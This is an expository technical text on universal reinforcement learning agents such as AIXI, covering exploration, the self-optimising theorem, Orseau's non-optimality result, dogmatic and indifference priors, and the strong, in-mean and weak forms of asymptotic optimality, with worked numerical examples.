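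An agent can also learn about other actions by sometimes choosing at random. Suppose that, whatever it observes, it has at least probability q of carrying out a certain plan over the next few steps. The error in its forecasts for that plan is then at most the total variation distance between its on-policy forecasts and the truth, divided by q. If it pulls the right lever with probability 0.01 at each step, the error for one such pull is at most 100 times that distance. For ten pulls of that lever in a row, the factor is 10^20. Both errors still converge to zero, but the guarantee for long plans is extremely weak at any realistic time, and the agent continually loses reward through the random pulls.

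Leike reports that agents that seek information instead of reward also learn the value of actions they don't take. An agent can act well without learning this much, because it doesn't need precise forecasts about plans that could not be best. Leike and colleagues note that in some environment classes Thompson sampling does not produce accurate forecasts for all policies, although its value still approaches the optimum in expectation.

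### When the agent also predicts itself

In the standard model, the agent's own action is not evidence about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops this assumption. Its agents have a prior over *universes*, each of which assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its percepts. If the prior has a grain of truth, Blackwell and Dubins' theorem applies to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, and the agent learns to predict both what it will observe and what it will do.

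The odds between two hypotheses can now change even when both assign the same probabilities to the percepts the agent has received. Suppose the agent chooses left at each step with probability 90% in one universe and 60% in another. Ten left choices multiply the odds in favour of the first by 1.5^10, or about 58. If the right lever also behaves differently in the two universes, the agent's beliefs about that lever change without the agent touching it. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how the prior links the agent's behaviour to the rest of the universe.

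The paper allows such links mainly because agents can resemble one another, for example as copies of the same AI model. An agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its copy can treat its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice. It then cooperates, because it expects mutual cooperation if it cooperates and mutual defection if it defects.

Self-prediction does not ensure that the agent learns what untried actions would lead to. If two universes assign the same probabilities to everything the agent does and observes, their relative odds never change. Suppose two players always cooperate, and one believes that if it defected, the other would too, when in fact the other would cooperate regardless. Every round of mutual cooperation fits both possibilities, so the false belief can persist, and the player never discovers that defecting would have earned it more.

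The paper's convergence result allows for this. Its embedded agents provably approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each policy is a best response to the agent's own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. An *embedded equilibrium* instead uses the true similarities between the agents. Where observations don't reveal the true similarities, an agent's beliefs about them depend on its prior. The universal version of the theory uses a prior that favours universes with similar agents because those universes have shorter descriptions.

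## Does AIXI eventually act optimally in every computable environment?

The agent with two levers got stuck because its prior gave the better lever too little weight. AIXI can get stuck in the same way, even though its prior gives some weight to every computable environment, including the true one. Early work on AIXI gave some reason to hope it would avoid this problem, because Bayes-optimal policies learn to act optimally in some large classes of environments.

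### The self-optimising theorem

A policy is *self-optimising* in a class of environments if its value converges to the optimal value in each of them. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) proves that if any policy is self-optimising in a class, the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is too. The theorem makes no other assumption about the class.

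The proof compares the Bayes-optimal policy with a self-optimising rival. Let Δ(ν) be the rival's optimality gap in environment ν. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average value under the prior, so its average gap is no larger than the rival's. Its gap in the true environment μ, multiplied by w(μ), is one term of its own average, and none of the other terms is negative. Therefore

gap of the Bayes-optimal policy in μ ≤ (1/w(μ)) · Σ_ν w(ν)Δ(ν).

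If the rival policy comes within 0.001 of the optimum in every environment and the true environment has a prior weight of 1/50, the Bayes-optimal policy comes within 0.05 of the optimum in the true environment. If the rival's gap goes to zero in each environment, the weighted sum of its gaps also goes to zero.

Hutter first proves this for the average reward over a fixed lifetime of m steps, as m grows. In the discounted version, posterior weights replace prior weights, and the argument still works because the posterior weight of the truth does not converge to zero. But this version requires more of the rival, which must take over at step k, after the history that the Bayes-optimal agent has produced, and do nearly as well as possible from there. If the Bayes-optimal agent has not explored, the rival must explore, and the reward it loses by doing so counts against it.

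The main application is to ergodic Markov decision processes, which Hutter defines as those in which some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. A suitable rival acts at random for a while, estimates how the environment responds, and then follows the best policy for its estimates. Over a lifetime of m steps, k random steps lower the average reward by up to about k/m, and the remaining errors in the estimates lower it by about 1/√k. Setting k = m^(2/3) makes both losses shrink in proportion to m^(−1/3).

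With discounting, the random phase must take up a negligible part of the effective horizon, so the horizon has to keep growing. Hutter requires that γ_(k+1)/γ_k tend to 1, which holds for γ_k = 1/k² but not for geometric discounting. At γ = 0.9, ten random steps take up 65% of the remaining discount weight, no matter when they occur.

The theorem does not settle how AIXI behaves, because the class of all computable environments has no self-optimising policy. For lifetime reward, Hutter's heaven-and-hell pair shows this, since no policy does well in both environments. The theorem also does not guarantee that AIXI will learn to act well when its true environment is an ergodic Markov decision process, because the theorem requires a mixture over that class and AIXI's mixture contains far more. Leike and Hutter showed that without further assumptions about the universal Turing machine that defines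 the prior, AIXI cannot be guaranteed to succeed in every ergodic Markov decision process, nor in every bandit problem or every sequence prediction task.

### Hutter's conjecture and Orseau's theorem

Hutter nevertheless conjectured in the 2005 book that AIXI is *weakly asymptotically optimal* in all computable environments, including stochastic ones. Weak asymptotic optimality requires the optimality gap, averaged over all steps so far, to tend to zero with probability one. An agent can meet this standard while making infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the share of time they take up tends to zero. It could therefore keep exploring forever, at longer and longer intervals.

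Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010. According to Lattimore and Hutter, he showed that no Bayesian agent with a static prior is weakly asymptotically optimal in this class, and the key step is showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this somewhat surprising, because researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

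A *static* prior is one that the agent fixes at the start and then updates only by Bayes' rule. The theorem holds for every such prior over the class, so the failure does not depend on an unlucky choice of weights. The theorem also requires a discount function for which a program can calculate the agent's effective horizon at each step, a condition that appears in the title of Orseau's follow-up paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). This requirement is mild, since all the well-known discount functions are computable.

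### Why AIXI stops exploring

One proof of the result uses on-policy convergence and two environments. In the first, "penalty", the agent chooses between a safe action, which pays 1/2, and a risky one. If the agent takes the risky action at step t, it receives nothing for H_t(1/t) steps, whatever it does, and then the environment returns to normal. By the definition of the effective horizon, at most 1/t of the discount weight remaining at step t is left when the penalty ends. The value of taking the risky action at step t is therefore at most 1/(2t). If the horizon is computable, the environment is too, so it belongs to the class.

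Suppose that AIXI takes the risky action in "penalty" infinitely often. At those steps, the true value of its policy tends to zero. On-policy convergence then implies that AIXI's estimate of that value also tends to zero at those steps.

But the estimate cannot fall that low. "Penalty" is deterministic and predicts every percept correctly, so its posterior weight never drops below its prior weight w. Outside a penalty period, taking the safe action forever is worth 1/2 in "penalty", so it is worth at least w/2 in the mixture. AIXI follows the plan with the highest value in the mixture, so its estimate is at least w/2 whenever it is free to choose.

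If w is 1/1000, for example, AIXI's estimate is at least 0.0005. The true value of taking the risky action at step 1,000,000 is at most 0.0000005. AIXI can take it at that step only if it overestimates its own value by almost 0.0005, and by on-policy convergence, errors of that size occur only finitely often. So AIXI takes the risky action only finitely many times.

The second environment, "hidden prize", exploits this. It is identical to "penalty" until the last penalty has ended. From then on, taking the risky action even once gives the agent a reward of 1 at that step and every later step. It is also computable, because its program needs only the code for "penalty" and the time of the change.

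AIXI receives the same percepts in both environments, so it takes the same actions and never claims the prize. At every later step its value is 1/2, while the optimal value is 1. The average gap over time therefore tends to 1/2, so AIXI fails even the weak standard.

AIXI's policy never produces evidence that distinguishes the two environments, so AIXI never rules out "hidden prize". It still prefers the safe action because it gives enough weight to "penalty" and other environments where the risky action is bad.

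A growing horizon does not help here, although it brought the bandit agent back to an arm it had abandoned. In "penalty", the reward lost to a trial grows with the horizon, so a trial always loses the agent nearly all the reward it cares about. For the same reason, no rival could pass the self-optimising theorem's test here. After a long run of safe actions, a rival loses almost 1/2 in "penalty" if it takes the risky action, and 1/2 in "hidden prize" if it does not.

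Lattimore and Hutter showed that with geometric discounting, a single policy can be weakly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment, although for some other discount functions no policy is. So with geometric discounting, AIXI fails in "hidden prize" because it maximises expected reward under its prior, and an agent that explored more could have avoided this failure.

### Waiting for an unknown date

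Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example, in which an agent stops exploring even though a trial costs it only one step of reward. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays 0 before some unknown date and 1 from that date on. The date may never come. The agent gives "never" a prior probability of 1/2, and gives each date i = 0, 1, 2, … a probability of

1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)).

These probabilities are 1/4, 1/12, 1/24 and so on, and they add up to the other 1/2. The discount factor is 0.9.

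If the agent always takes action 0, its value is 0.5. Suppose that it tries action 1 once, at step 0, and goes back to action 0 if the trial fails. With probability 1/4 the date is 0, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for ever. Otherwise it loses one step's reward. The plan is worth

0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875,

so the Bayes-optimal agent must explore at some point.

Suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and receives 0. This rules out every date up to 100. The later dates had a total prior probability of 1/204, compared with 1/2 for "never", so the agent now believes in "never" with probability 102/103. Taking action 0 gives it no information about the date, so this belief stays the same while it waits, and another failed trial would strengthen it.

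Could a later trial still be worthwhile? Assume, generously, that a trial earns the agent the full value of 1 in every case where the date eventually comes. In the "never" case, the agent loses at least one step's reward and has a value of at most 0.45. The trial is therefore worth at most

(102/103) · 0.45 + (1/103) · 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than the 0.5 from staying with action 0. Waiting longer before the trial does not change this bound. As time passes, it becomes more likely that any date after 100 has already arrived, but the probability that there is such a date remains 1/103.

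Cohen and colleagues chose step 100 for convenience, and the same calculation works for other steps. After a failure at step f, the probability that action 1 will ever give a reward is 1/(f + 3).

| Step of the latest failure | Probability that action 1 ever pays | Upper bound on the value of another trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0.633 |
| 5 | 1/8 | 0.519 |
| 8 | 1/11 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 1/23 | 0.474 |
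| 100 | 1/103 | 0.455 |

A failure at step 8 or later ends exploration permanently. The bound for step 8 is exactly 0.5, but an actual trial is worth less than that because the date might come after the trial. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore fails at most nine times, once at each step from 0 to 8, before it stops exploring.

If the date comes after the last trial, the agent never finds out. From that date on, it earns 1/2 at each step when it could earn 1, so its optimality gap is 0.5. This happens in infinitely many of the environments the agent considered possible from the start, one for each date after the last trial.

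Like the bandit agent that quits after two failures, this agent chooses correctly given its prior. If the date were drawn from that prior, further trials after a failure at step 100 would only lose reward in 102 of every 103 cases. But an asymptotically optimal agent has to succeed in every environment of the class, including those it considers very improbable.

Such an agent would have to keep trying action 1 until it produced a reward, for example on a doubling schedule like the one used for forced pulls in the bandit example. However, the Bayesian agent estimates that each trial after a failure at step 100 would lower its value at the time of the trial by at least 0.045.

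A growing horizon would solve the problem in this small class, as it did for the bandit agent. With the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), a failed trial at step t lowers value by only 0.5/(t + 1), which shrinks to zero as t grows. A rival policy that tries action 1 once when it takes over, then keeps whichever action is better, now meets the condition in Hutter's theorem, so the Bayes-optimal agent becomes optimal whatever the date. For instance, after a failure at step 100, trying again at any step from 204 onwards is better than never trying again. The growing horizon helps here because each trial lasts a single step. It doesn't help in "penalty", where the environment makes the trial last as long as the agent's horizon.

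Orseau concludes in a follow-up paper that AIXI can be suboptimal in a certain sense but its behaviour is still the most rational. Cohen and colleagues likewise find it reasonable for AIXI to decide that more exploration is not worth the risk. Both judgements take the agent's prior as given, and the agent that stops after step 100 has a fairly sensible one. With a less sensible prior, the same reasoning can keep an agent from ever trying an action that would have yielded reward from the first step.

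## How badly can a prior mislead a universal agent?

The agent waiting for an unknown date made up to nine failed trials before it gave up. Some universal priors stop an agent from trying even once. Leike and Hutter proved this with the *dogmatic prior*, which gives most of its weight to a world that permanently punishes any departure from one chosen policy. That policy can be any computable policy, however bad. The agent still counts as an AIXI because its prior gives positive weight to every environment in the class.

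### A prior built around one policy

Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ, a computable deterministic policy π and a small number ε > 0, and define a new environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν gives each percept the same probability as ξ does. The first action that deviates from π sends the agent to Hutter's "hell", where it receives a blank observation and a reward of 0 from that step on, whatever it does.

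The dogmatic mixture combines this environment with the original mixture:

ξ' = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

The prior is still universal, because every environment keeps at least ε/2 times its old weight. The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows.

The environment ν must also belong to the agent's class. Leike and Hutter use a class slightly larger than the computable environments. It includes every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, even if the program cannot determine how close its approximation is. The mixture ξ is in this class, and so is ν, because a program can check each action against π.

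### Why the agent never departs

Suppose the agent has followed π throughout a history h, and V^π_ξ(h), the value of continuing with π under the original mixture ξ, is greater than ε. By the theorem, π's next action is then the only optimal one under ξ'.

The proof first works out what the agent believes after h. Since the agent has followed π, ν and ξ have given the same probability to everything it has seen, so ν(h) = ξ(h). By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of ν is

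½ · ξ(h) / (½ · ξ(h) + (ε/2) · ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε).

The remaining weight, ε/(1 + ε), belongs to ξ. The history cancels out, so these weights stay the same as long as the agent follows π. The agent keeps learning which environments in ξ fit its percepts, but it learns nothing about whether departing from π leads to hell.

The value of a plan under ξ' is the average of its values under ν and ξ, with these two weights. If the agent continues with π, the two values are equal, and the average is

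1/(1 + ε) · V^π_ξ(h) + ε/(1 + ε) · V^π_ξ(h) = V^π_ξ(h),

which is greater than ε by assumption. If the agent takes any other action, its value under ν is 0 and its value under ξ is at most 1. The average is then at most

1/(1 + ε) · 0 + ε/(1 + ε) · 1 = ε/(1 + ε),

which is less than ε. Following π is therefore strictly better.

Suppose that ε = 0.01 and that π always presses the left of two buttons. In the real environment, each press of the left button gives a reward of 0.02, and the right button would give 1. The agent gives ν a weight of about 0.990. On-policy convergence brings its estimate for the left button to the correct 0.02. But it values pressing the right button at no more than 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, even if ξ assigns probability close to 1 to the right button giving a reward of 1. If its estimate for the left button always stays above 0.01, the agent presses the left button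 forever and gives up 98% of the reward it could have had.

Unlike the bandit agent, which abandoned an arm after two failures, this agent has no evidence against the right button.

### What one departure would change

The environment ν predicts a reward of exactly 0 after a departure. If the agent pressed the right button once and received 1, the weight of ν would drop to zero, and the agent would act from then on like an ordinary AIXI with the mixture ξ. The dogmatic belief persists only because the agent never presses that button.

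Even an unrewarded departure would end ν's influence on the agent's choices. Afterwards, every action would be worth 0 in ν, so the agent's choice would depend on ξ alone, however much weight ν still had.

A supervisor could therefore fix this agent by forcing it to press the right button once. But with a small change to the prior, forced trials fail if they stop after any fixed time. Suppose ν copies ξ for the first million steps, whatever the agent does, and punishes departures only after that. Forced trials during those steps cannot distinguish ν from ξ, so the agent's weights on the two stay the same.

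The agent may also abandon π on its own if π goes badly enough. The theorem no longer applies when the expected reward from π falls to ε or below, because the agent then has little to lose by deviating. With ε = 0.01, if ξ expects the right button to be worth 0.5, pressing it is worth about 0.005 to the dogmatic agent. The agent presses it when every plan that starts with the left button is worth less than that.

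A prior cannot keep the agent following a policy that earns nothing forever, because the agent's estimate of the policy's value would fall to zero while ξ still gave some weight to reaching heaven by deviating. But even a small steady reward is enough to keep the agent on a policy, because whoever designs the prior can choose a smaller ε.

### Imitating any computable policy

With the right dogmatic prior, AIXI can imitate any computable policy π closely enough that their initial values differ by less than any chosen margin. Suppose the margin is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.9. The first 44 steps then carry just over 99% of the discount weight. There are finitely many possible histories of up to 44 steps, and π has positive value under ξ after each of them, so some positive threshold lies below all of these values. A dogmatic prior built with this threshold makes the agent follow π for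 all 44 steps, and whatever it does later changes its initial value by less than 0.01.

This holds in every environment, including uncomputable ones. The policy π could be to do nothing. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the imitation is exact and π doesn't have to be computable, because a finite table can store all of its actions.

Leike and Hutter apply this result to some standard problems. In a bandit problem, AIXI can get stuck on any arm with a positive average reward. In a Markov decision process, it can keep repeating any loop of states that yields some reward. In sequence prediction, where the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, a policy that gets only every third bit right averages a reward of 1/3. With the corresponding dogmatic prior, AIXI follows this policy and does worse than guessing by coin toss, which averages 1/2.

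In sequence prediction, an agent that cares only about the next reward is an exception and does learn to predict the sequence. The policy above is wrong on two bits out of three, and the agent learns to expect a reward close to 0 from it on those bits. The agent therefore tries the other bit, whereas an agent with a longer horizon would keep to the policy to avoid losing the reward from later correct predictions. A one-step horizon would not help the agent with the two buttons, because hell begins with the action that departs from the policy, and the left button's expected next reward is always 0.02, which is above ε.

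Leike and Hutter also show that an AIXI with a bad prior can score close to the minimum on Legg–Hutter intelligence, which is the average value under a reference universal prior. They further show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of environments considered, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

### Priors that cause indifference or paralysis

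Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* makes every action look equally good to the agent. It requires an agent with a lifetime of m steps, after which rewards don't count. With two actions, 0 and 1, the prior is built from a universal machine that reads the first m bits of each program as a key and runs the rest of the program as usual. If the key's bit for the current step is 1, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the rest of the program.

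All keys have the same weight, so each action is equally likely to arrive as a 0 or a 1. If one button gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, the agent expects 0.5 from either action. Trying an action doesn't help, because the key's bit for one step is independent of its bit for the next. Every policy is therefore optimal, and the agent's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. If the agent lived longer and the machine stayed the same, the agent's actions would matter again once the key ran out.

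Leike adds a *Gödel prior*, which leaves AIXItl, a computable approximation to AIXI, with no policy to follow. AIXItl considers only policies with a proof that they will achieve their claimed value. The prior uses a machine that also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and would output an impossible value if it found one. If the axioms are consistent, this never happens, and the machine computes exactly what the original does. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl cannot verify any policy.

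### Why a pure predictor recovers

AIXI builds on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which uses the same kind of prior for sequences that the predictor observes without acting. The choice of universal machine matters much less for prediction than for AIXI. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs if each program starts with a suitable compiler, so the shortest descriptions of a sequence on the two machines differ in length by at most a constant. This result is known as the *invariance theorem*. The number of errors on a computable sequence is at most proportional to the length of its shortest description, so changing the machine raises this limit by at most a constant.

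*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) extends this to trained predictors that approximate a universal mixture. Changing the machine affects their average-case guarantee only through constants that depend on the two machines, not on the environment or the sequence length. These constants can still be large. If description lengths on the two machines differ by up to c bits, the predictor's approximation error can count up to about 4^c times as much, or about a million times for c = 10.

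Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example of how much a prior can depend on the choice of machine. A "bad" machine outputs one particular string of a million random bits when its input is 0. When the input starts with 1, it runs the rest of the input on an ordinary machine. The string has a probability of more than 1/2 on the bad machine and about 2^−1,000,000 on the ordinary one. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) likewise cautions that the invariance of these priors is far from guaranteeing that they make the same predictions.

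A predictor can recover from a bad prior because it sees the same data whatever it forecasts. Suppose it favours a false hypothesis over the true one by 100 to 1, and the false one gives each bit that arrives a probability of 1/2 while the true one gives it a probability of 1. After seven bits the predictor favours the true hypothesis, because 2^7 = 128 is greater than 100.

With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic agent also starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of ν over ξ. Along any fixed sequence of actions, ξ' predicts percepts almost as well as ξ. It gives every history at least ε/2 = 1/200 of the probability that ξ gives it, so its total log loss over the whole infinite future exceeds that of ξ by at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. But an agent that uses ξ' to choose its actions can miss out on almost all of its reward for ever, because it never makes the observations that would distinguish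 ν from ξ. Leike concludes that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

### Are such priors unnatural?

Leike and Hutter accept that their machines, which seem chosen only to cause trouble, should count as unnatural, but it is hard to define "natural" in a way that excludes them. Preferring short programs does not exclude them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that a suitable choice of machine makes the standard prior, 2 to the minus description length, dogmatic. The programming language only has to give the punishing environment a very short program.

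A possible test is the length of the compilers between a suspect machine and a trusted reference machine U. Leike gives these upper bounds, where K is description length on U:

| Prior | Extra bits to run U on the bad machine | Extra bits to run the bad machine on U |
|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic | −log₂ ε, rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant |
| Indifference | m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant |
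| Gödel | 0 | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) + a constant |

At ε = 0.01, running U on the dogmatic machine takes only 7 extra bits, so anything simple on U is nearly as simple on the dogmatic machine. The compiler in the other direction can also be fairly short if U has a short description and π is a simple rule such as "always press the left button". The compiler lengths for Müller's bad machine are far more unequal, at one bit in one direction and about a million in the other, so a test that rejects it could easily accept a dogmatic machine.

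The test also needs a trusted machine to start from. Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the problem to the choice of that machine.

Müller tried to find natural weights for universal machines without first choosing one to trust. After a universal machine reads one random bit, it acts as a new machine that may treat the rest of its input differently. Repeating this step, while keeping only universal machines, gives a random walk among them. Machines that are hard for others to emulate should come up rarely, so the long-run share of visits to each machine could serve as its weight.

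But these long-run shares do not exist. Müller constructed an endless chain of different universal machines in which the i-th machine reads i bits and passes to the next machine unless all of them are 0. The probability of moving along the chain for ever is

(1 − 1/2) · (1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/8) · … ≈ 0.289,

so the walk may never come back to where it started, and no stable distribution can form.

Some restricted sets of machines do have stable shares, but renaming the outputs by a computable rule turns any such set into another that is no less natural. Müller argues that this ambiguity will affect every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine.

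Averaging over all universal machines does not single out a natural prior either. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proved that a prior over sequences is universal if and only if it is an average of universal priors. Any such prior, however biased, is therefore an average over all machines for some choice of weights. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that once computable approximations replace the ideal predictor, the difference between a natural machine and a "gruesome" one may never disappear, even in prediction.

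A prior seems unlikely to be dogmatic by accident. In an ordinary programming language, changing a 0 to a 1 turns a program that punishes departures from π into one that rewards them. The two programs should have similar lengths and therefore similar weights, so the threat and the promise should roughly cancel. This argument is informal and does not prove the claim. If the punishing program were only 7 bits shorter, the threat would be 128 times as probable as the promise, and the invariance theorem does not rule out differences that small.

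### Dogma in smaller classes

The original construction needs a class that contains the mixture ξ, because ν copies ξ, but the class of computable environments does not contain ξ. Leike therefore changed the proof so that each environment in the class has a twin, which behaves identically while the agent follows π and gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates from π. The twin is computable if the environment and π are.

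The new prior leaves each environment that is not itself a twin with a fraction ε of its old weight and moves the rest to its twin. If ρ is the average of the twins under the old weights, the new mixture is

ξ' = ε · ξ + (1 − ε) · ρ.

As long as the agent follows π, ξ and ρ make the same predictions, so their weights stay at ε and 1 − ε. Following π is again worth V^π_ξ(h), and departing from it is worth at most ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent can learn exactly how the left button behaves and still give the twins 99 times as much weight as the originals.

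Leike says that a badly chosen prior can mislead an agent that uses a Bayesian mixture whenever the class includes environments where the agent can make irreversible mistakes. By Hutter's self-optimising theorem, ergodic Markov decision processes with a growing horizon are an exception. A bad prior over that class can delay optimal behaviour for a very long time but cannot prevent it.

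## Which kinds of eventual optimality can any agent achieve?

A dogmatic prior can make a Bayes-optimal agent follow almost any policy. Asymptotic optimality does not depend on a prior, but whether any agent can achieve it depends on how strictly the optimality gap must vanish.

### Three ways for the gap to vanish

Let d_t be the optimality gap at step t, along the history that the policy has produced so far. The history can involve chance, so d_t is a random quantity. A policy is

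- *strongly asymptotically optimal* if d_t → 0 with probability one,
- *asymptotically optimal in mean* if E[d_t] → 0,
- *weakly asymptotically optimal* if (d_1 + … + d_t)/t → 0 with probability one,

and in each case this must hold in every environment of the class. Lattimore and Hutter introduced the strong and weak forms. The gap always lies between 0 and 1, so the in-mean form is equivalent to another condition: for every ε > 0, the probability that the gap exceeds ε tends to zero.

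Strong optimality implies both of the other forms. Kim and Lee also use a relaxed version of it, *strong asymptotic ε-optimality*, which allows a permanent gap of up to ε.

### Mistakes on a schedule and mistakes by chance

Leike and colleagues use an example with two arms, one that always gives reward 1 and one that always gives reward 0. The policy pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good arm otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the gap is at least 0.1 each time it pulls the bad arm, so the policy is not strongly optimal. Nothing here is random, so the expected gap does not vanish either.

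The policy is still weakly optimal. A mistake adds 0.1 to the gap at its own step, 0.09 at the step before, 0.081 at the step before that, and so on, for a total of at most 1. The first 1,024 steps contain 11 mistakes, so the average gap over those steps is at most about 0.011, and this average keeps falling.

Now suppose the agent tosses a coin at each step t and pulls the bad arm with probability 1/t. It makes about 14 mistakes on average in the first million steps, compared with 20 on the fixed schedule. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so with probability one the mistakes never stop. But this policy is strongly optimal in the two-armed example, because a policy's value averages over everything that may happen next, including the agent's own coin tosses. Just before step t, the chance of a mistake is 1/t at that step and lower at every later one, so the policy's value is within 1/t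 of the optimal value. A mistake loses the agent one reward, but that loss no longer affects the value at the next step, which counts only future rewards.

The same method solves the earlier problem of the unknown date, in which action 0 always gives reward 1/2 and action 1 starts giving reward 1 on a date that may never come. Suppose an agent tries action 1 with probability 1/t at step t until it gives reward 1, and then always takes it. If the date never comes, the gap is at most 1/(2t). If the date does come, the agent discovers this with probability one. If the date is step 100, the chance that the agent has not discovered it by step n is 99/n, which is 1% at step 9,900.

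The agent must toss the coin again at every step. If one toss commits it to several bad steps in a row, the gap jumps after the first of them, because the remaining losses are then certain. Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis from the posterior and follows the best policy for that hypothesis over a whole effective horizon. Leike and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal.

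A policy that commits to an arm for long stretches can also be optimal in mean but not weakly optimal. Divide time into blocks that double in length (step 1, steps 2–3, steps 4–7 and so on), and let the agent pull the bad arm throughout the nth block with probability 1/n. The chance of a mistake at each step tends to zero over time, and so does the expected gap. But with probability one there are infinitely many bad blocks. Each block is longer than all the earlier ones combined, so a late bad block brings the average gap back up to about 1/2 or more. The policy with mistakes at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is weakly optimal but not optimal in mean, so neither form implies the other.

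### Why a predictable agent cannot be strongly optimal

Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that when the discount weights are computable, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. A deterministic policy always takes the same action after a given history. The proof constructs an environment in which an agent earns less reward because it stopped exploring.

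In the first environment, the button "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" always pays 0. A strongly optimal agent may keep testing "down", but its tests must eventually be short. If it pressed "down" for long enough to use up a quarter of the remaining discount weight, its value at the start of that run would be at least 1/8 below the optimum. There must therefore be some step T after which it never makes a run that long. With γ = 0.9, three presses in a row are enough to use up a quarter of the remaining weight.

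The second environment is identical until step T. After that, completing a full run of "down" presses makes "down" give a reward of 1, starting with the last press of the run. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts such a run gets nothing for two presses and 1 for every later press, which is worth 0.81. The agent never completes a run after step T, so it sees the same percepts as in the first environment, behaves the same way, and has a value of at most 0.5. For any computable discount function, this construction keeps the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value at 1/4 or more from step T on. Kim and Lee therefore state the theorem in a stronger form, that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal for any ε below 1/4.

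The "hidden prize" environment that defeats AIXI relies on how a Bayes-optimal agent weighs risks, but the same construction works against every deterministic policy.

This argument does not work against an agent that acts at random, because such an agent need not have a step T after which long runs are ruled out. Suppose the agent presses "down" with probability t^(−1/3) at each step t, until "down" pays. In the first environment its gap is at most half of t^(−1/3), which tends to zero. The probability of starting three presses in a row at step t is about 1/t. At step 1,000,000, for example, the agent presses "down" with probability 1% and begins a run of three with probability about one in a million. The probabilities add up to infinity over all steps, so with probability one such runs keep occurring for as long as "down" does not pay. In the second environment the agent therefore eventually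 completes one and finds the prize.

Lattimore and Hutter state in their abstract that no agent can satisfy the strong version. In 2016, Leike and colleagues limited this claim to deterministic policies and said the question was open for stochastic ones. Leike also stressed this limit in his thesis that year. Cohen and colleagues answered the question in 2019 with an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. They proved that Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, if its effective horizon stays bounded.

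A fixed schedule of random presses would not have been enough for such a large class. If each press has probability t^(−1/3), a run of four has probability of about t^(−4/3). These probabilities have a finite sum, so the agent makes only finitely many runs of four and can miss a prize that requires one. Cohen and colleagues (2020) point out that rare opportunities cause a similar problem. If a door is open only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, an agent that tries it with probability 1/t makes only one attempt on average over its whole life. Reducing the exploration rate more slowly helps with that door, but not with one that opens even more rarely.

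### How far ahead the agent looks

Lattimore and Hutter prove that for some discount functions, no agent can achieve even weak optimality. Their proof uses the weights 1/(t(t+1)), which make the horizon grow in proportion to the agent's age. "Up" again gives a reward of 1/2, but "down" now gives 1/4.

Suppose a weakly optimal agent presses "down" at every step from t to 2t. The gap is then more than 1/16 throughout the first half of that stretch, which is a quarter of the first 2t steps, so the average gap at step 2t is more than 1/64. If the agent did this infinitely often, the average gap could not tend to zero, so there is some step T after which the agent never does it. In the second environment, pressing "down" from t to 2t, starting after step T, unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". Starting such a stretch is worth at least 5/8, and the agent's own value is at most 1/2, so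 the gap is at least 1/8 at every step once the agent is well past step T.

With geometric discounting, a run of three presses takes up a smaller and smaller share of the agent's life. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), the necessary test always takes as long as the agent has lived so far. Leike draws from such examples the general rule that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon. He also reports Tor Lattimore's broader 2013 theorem that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments if the effective horizon for some ε does not become negligible compared with t.

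Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent for geometric discounting. The agent acts as if it were in the first environment that fits its history from a fixed list of deterministic computable environments, and it explores in random bursts that grow longer over time. They expect its optimality proof to extend to horizons that grow more slowly than the logarithm of the time step t.

Optimality in mean doesn't depend on the horizon in this way. Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean for every discount function with a finite sum. The expected gap can still go to zero despite long tests if the tests become improbable enough, as the bad blocks did in the earlier example.

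Thompson sampling with the discount weights 1/(t(t+1)) is optimal in mean but not weakly optimal. Consider an environment where "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4. The agent can never rule out all the versions of this environment in which a long stretch of "down" unlocks a prize, because there is one for every starting step T. With probability one, it keeps drawing such versions from its posterior. Each time it draws one whose step T has passed, it presses "down" for at least as long as it has already run, which brings the time-averaged gap between the optimal value and its own back above 1/64.

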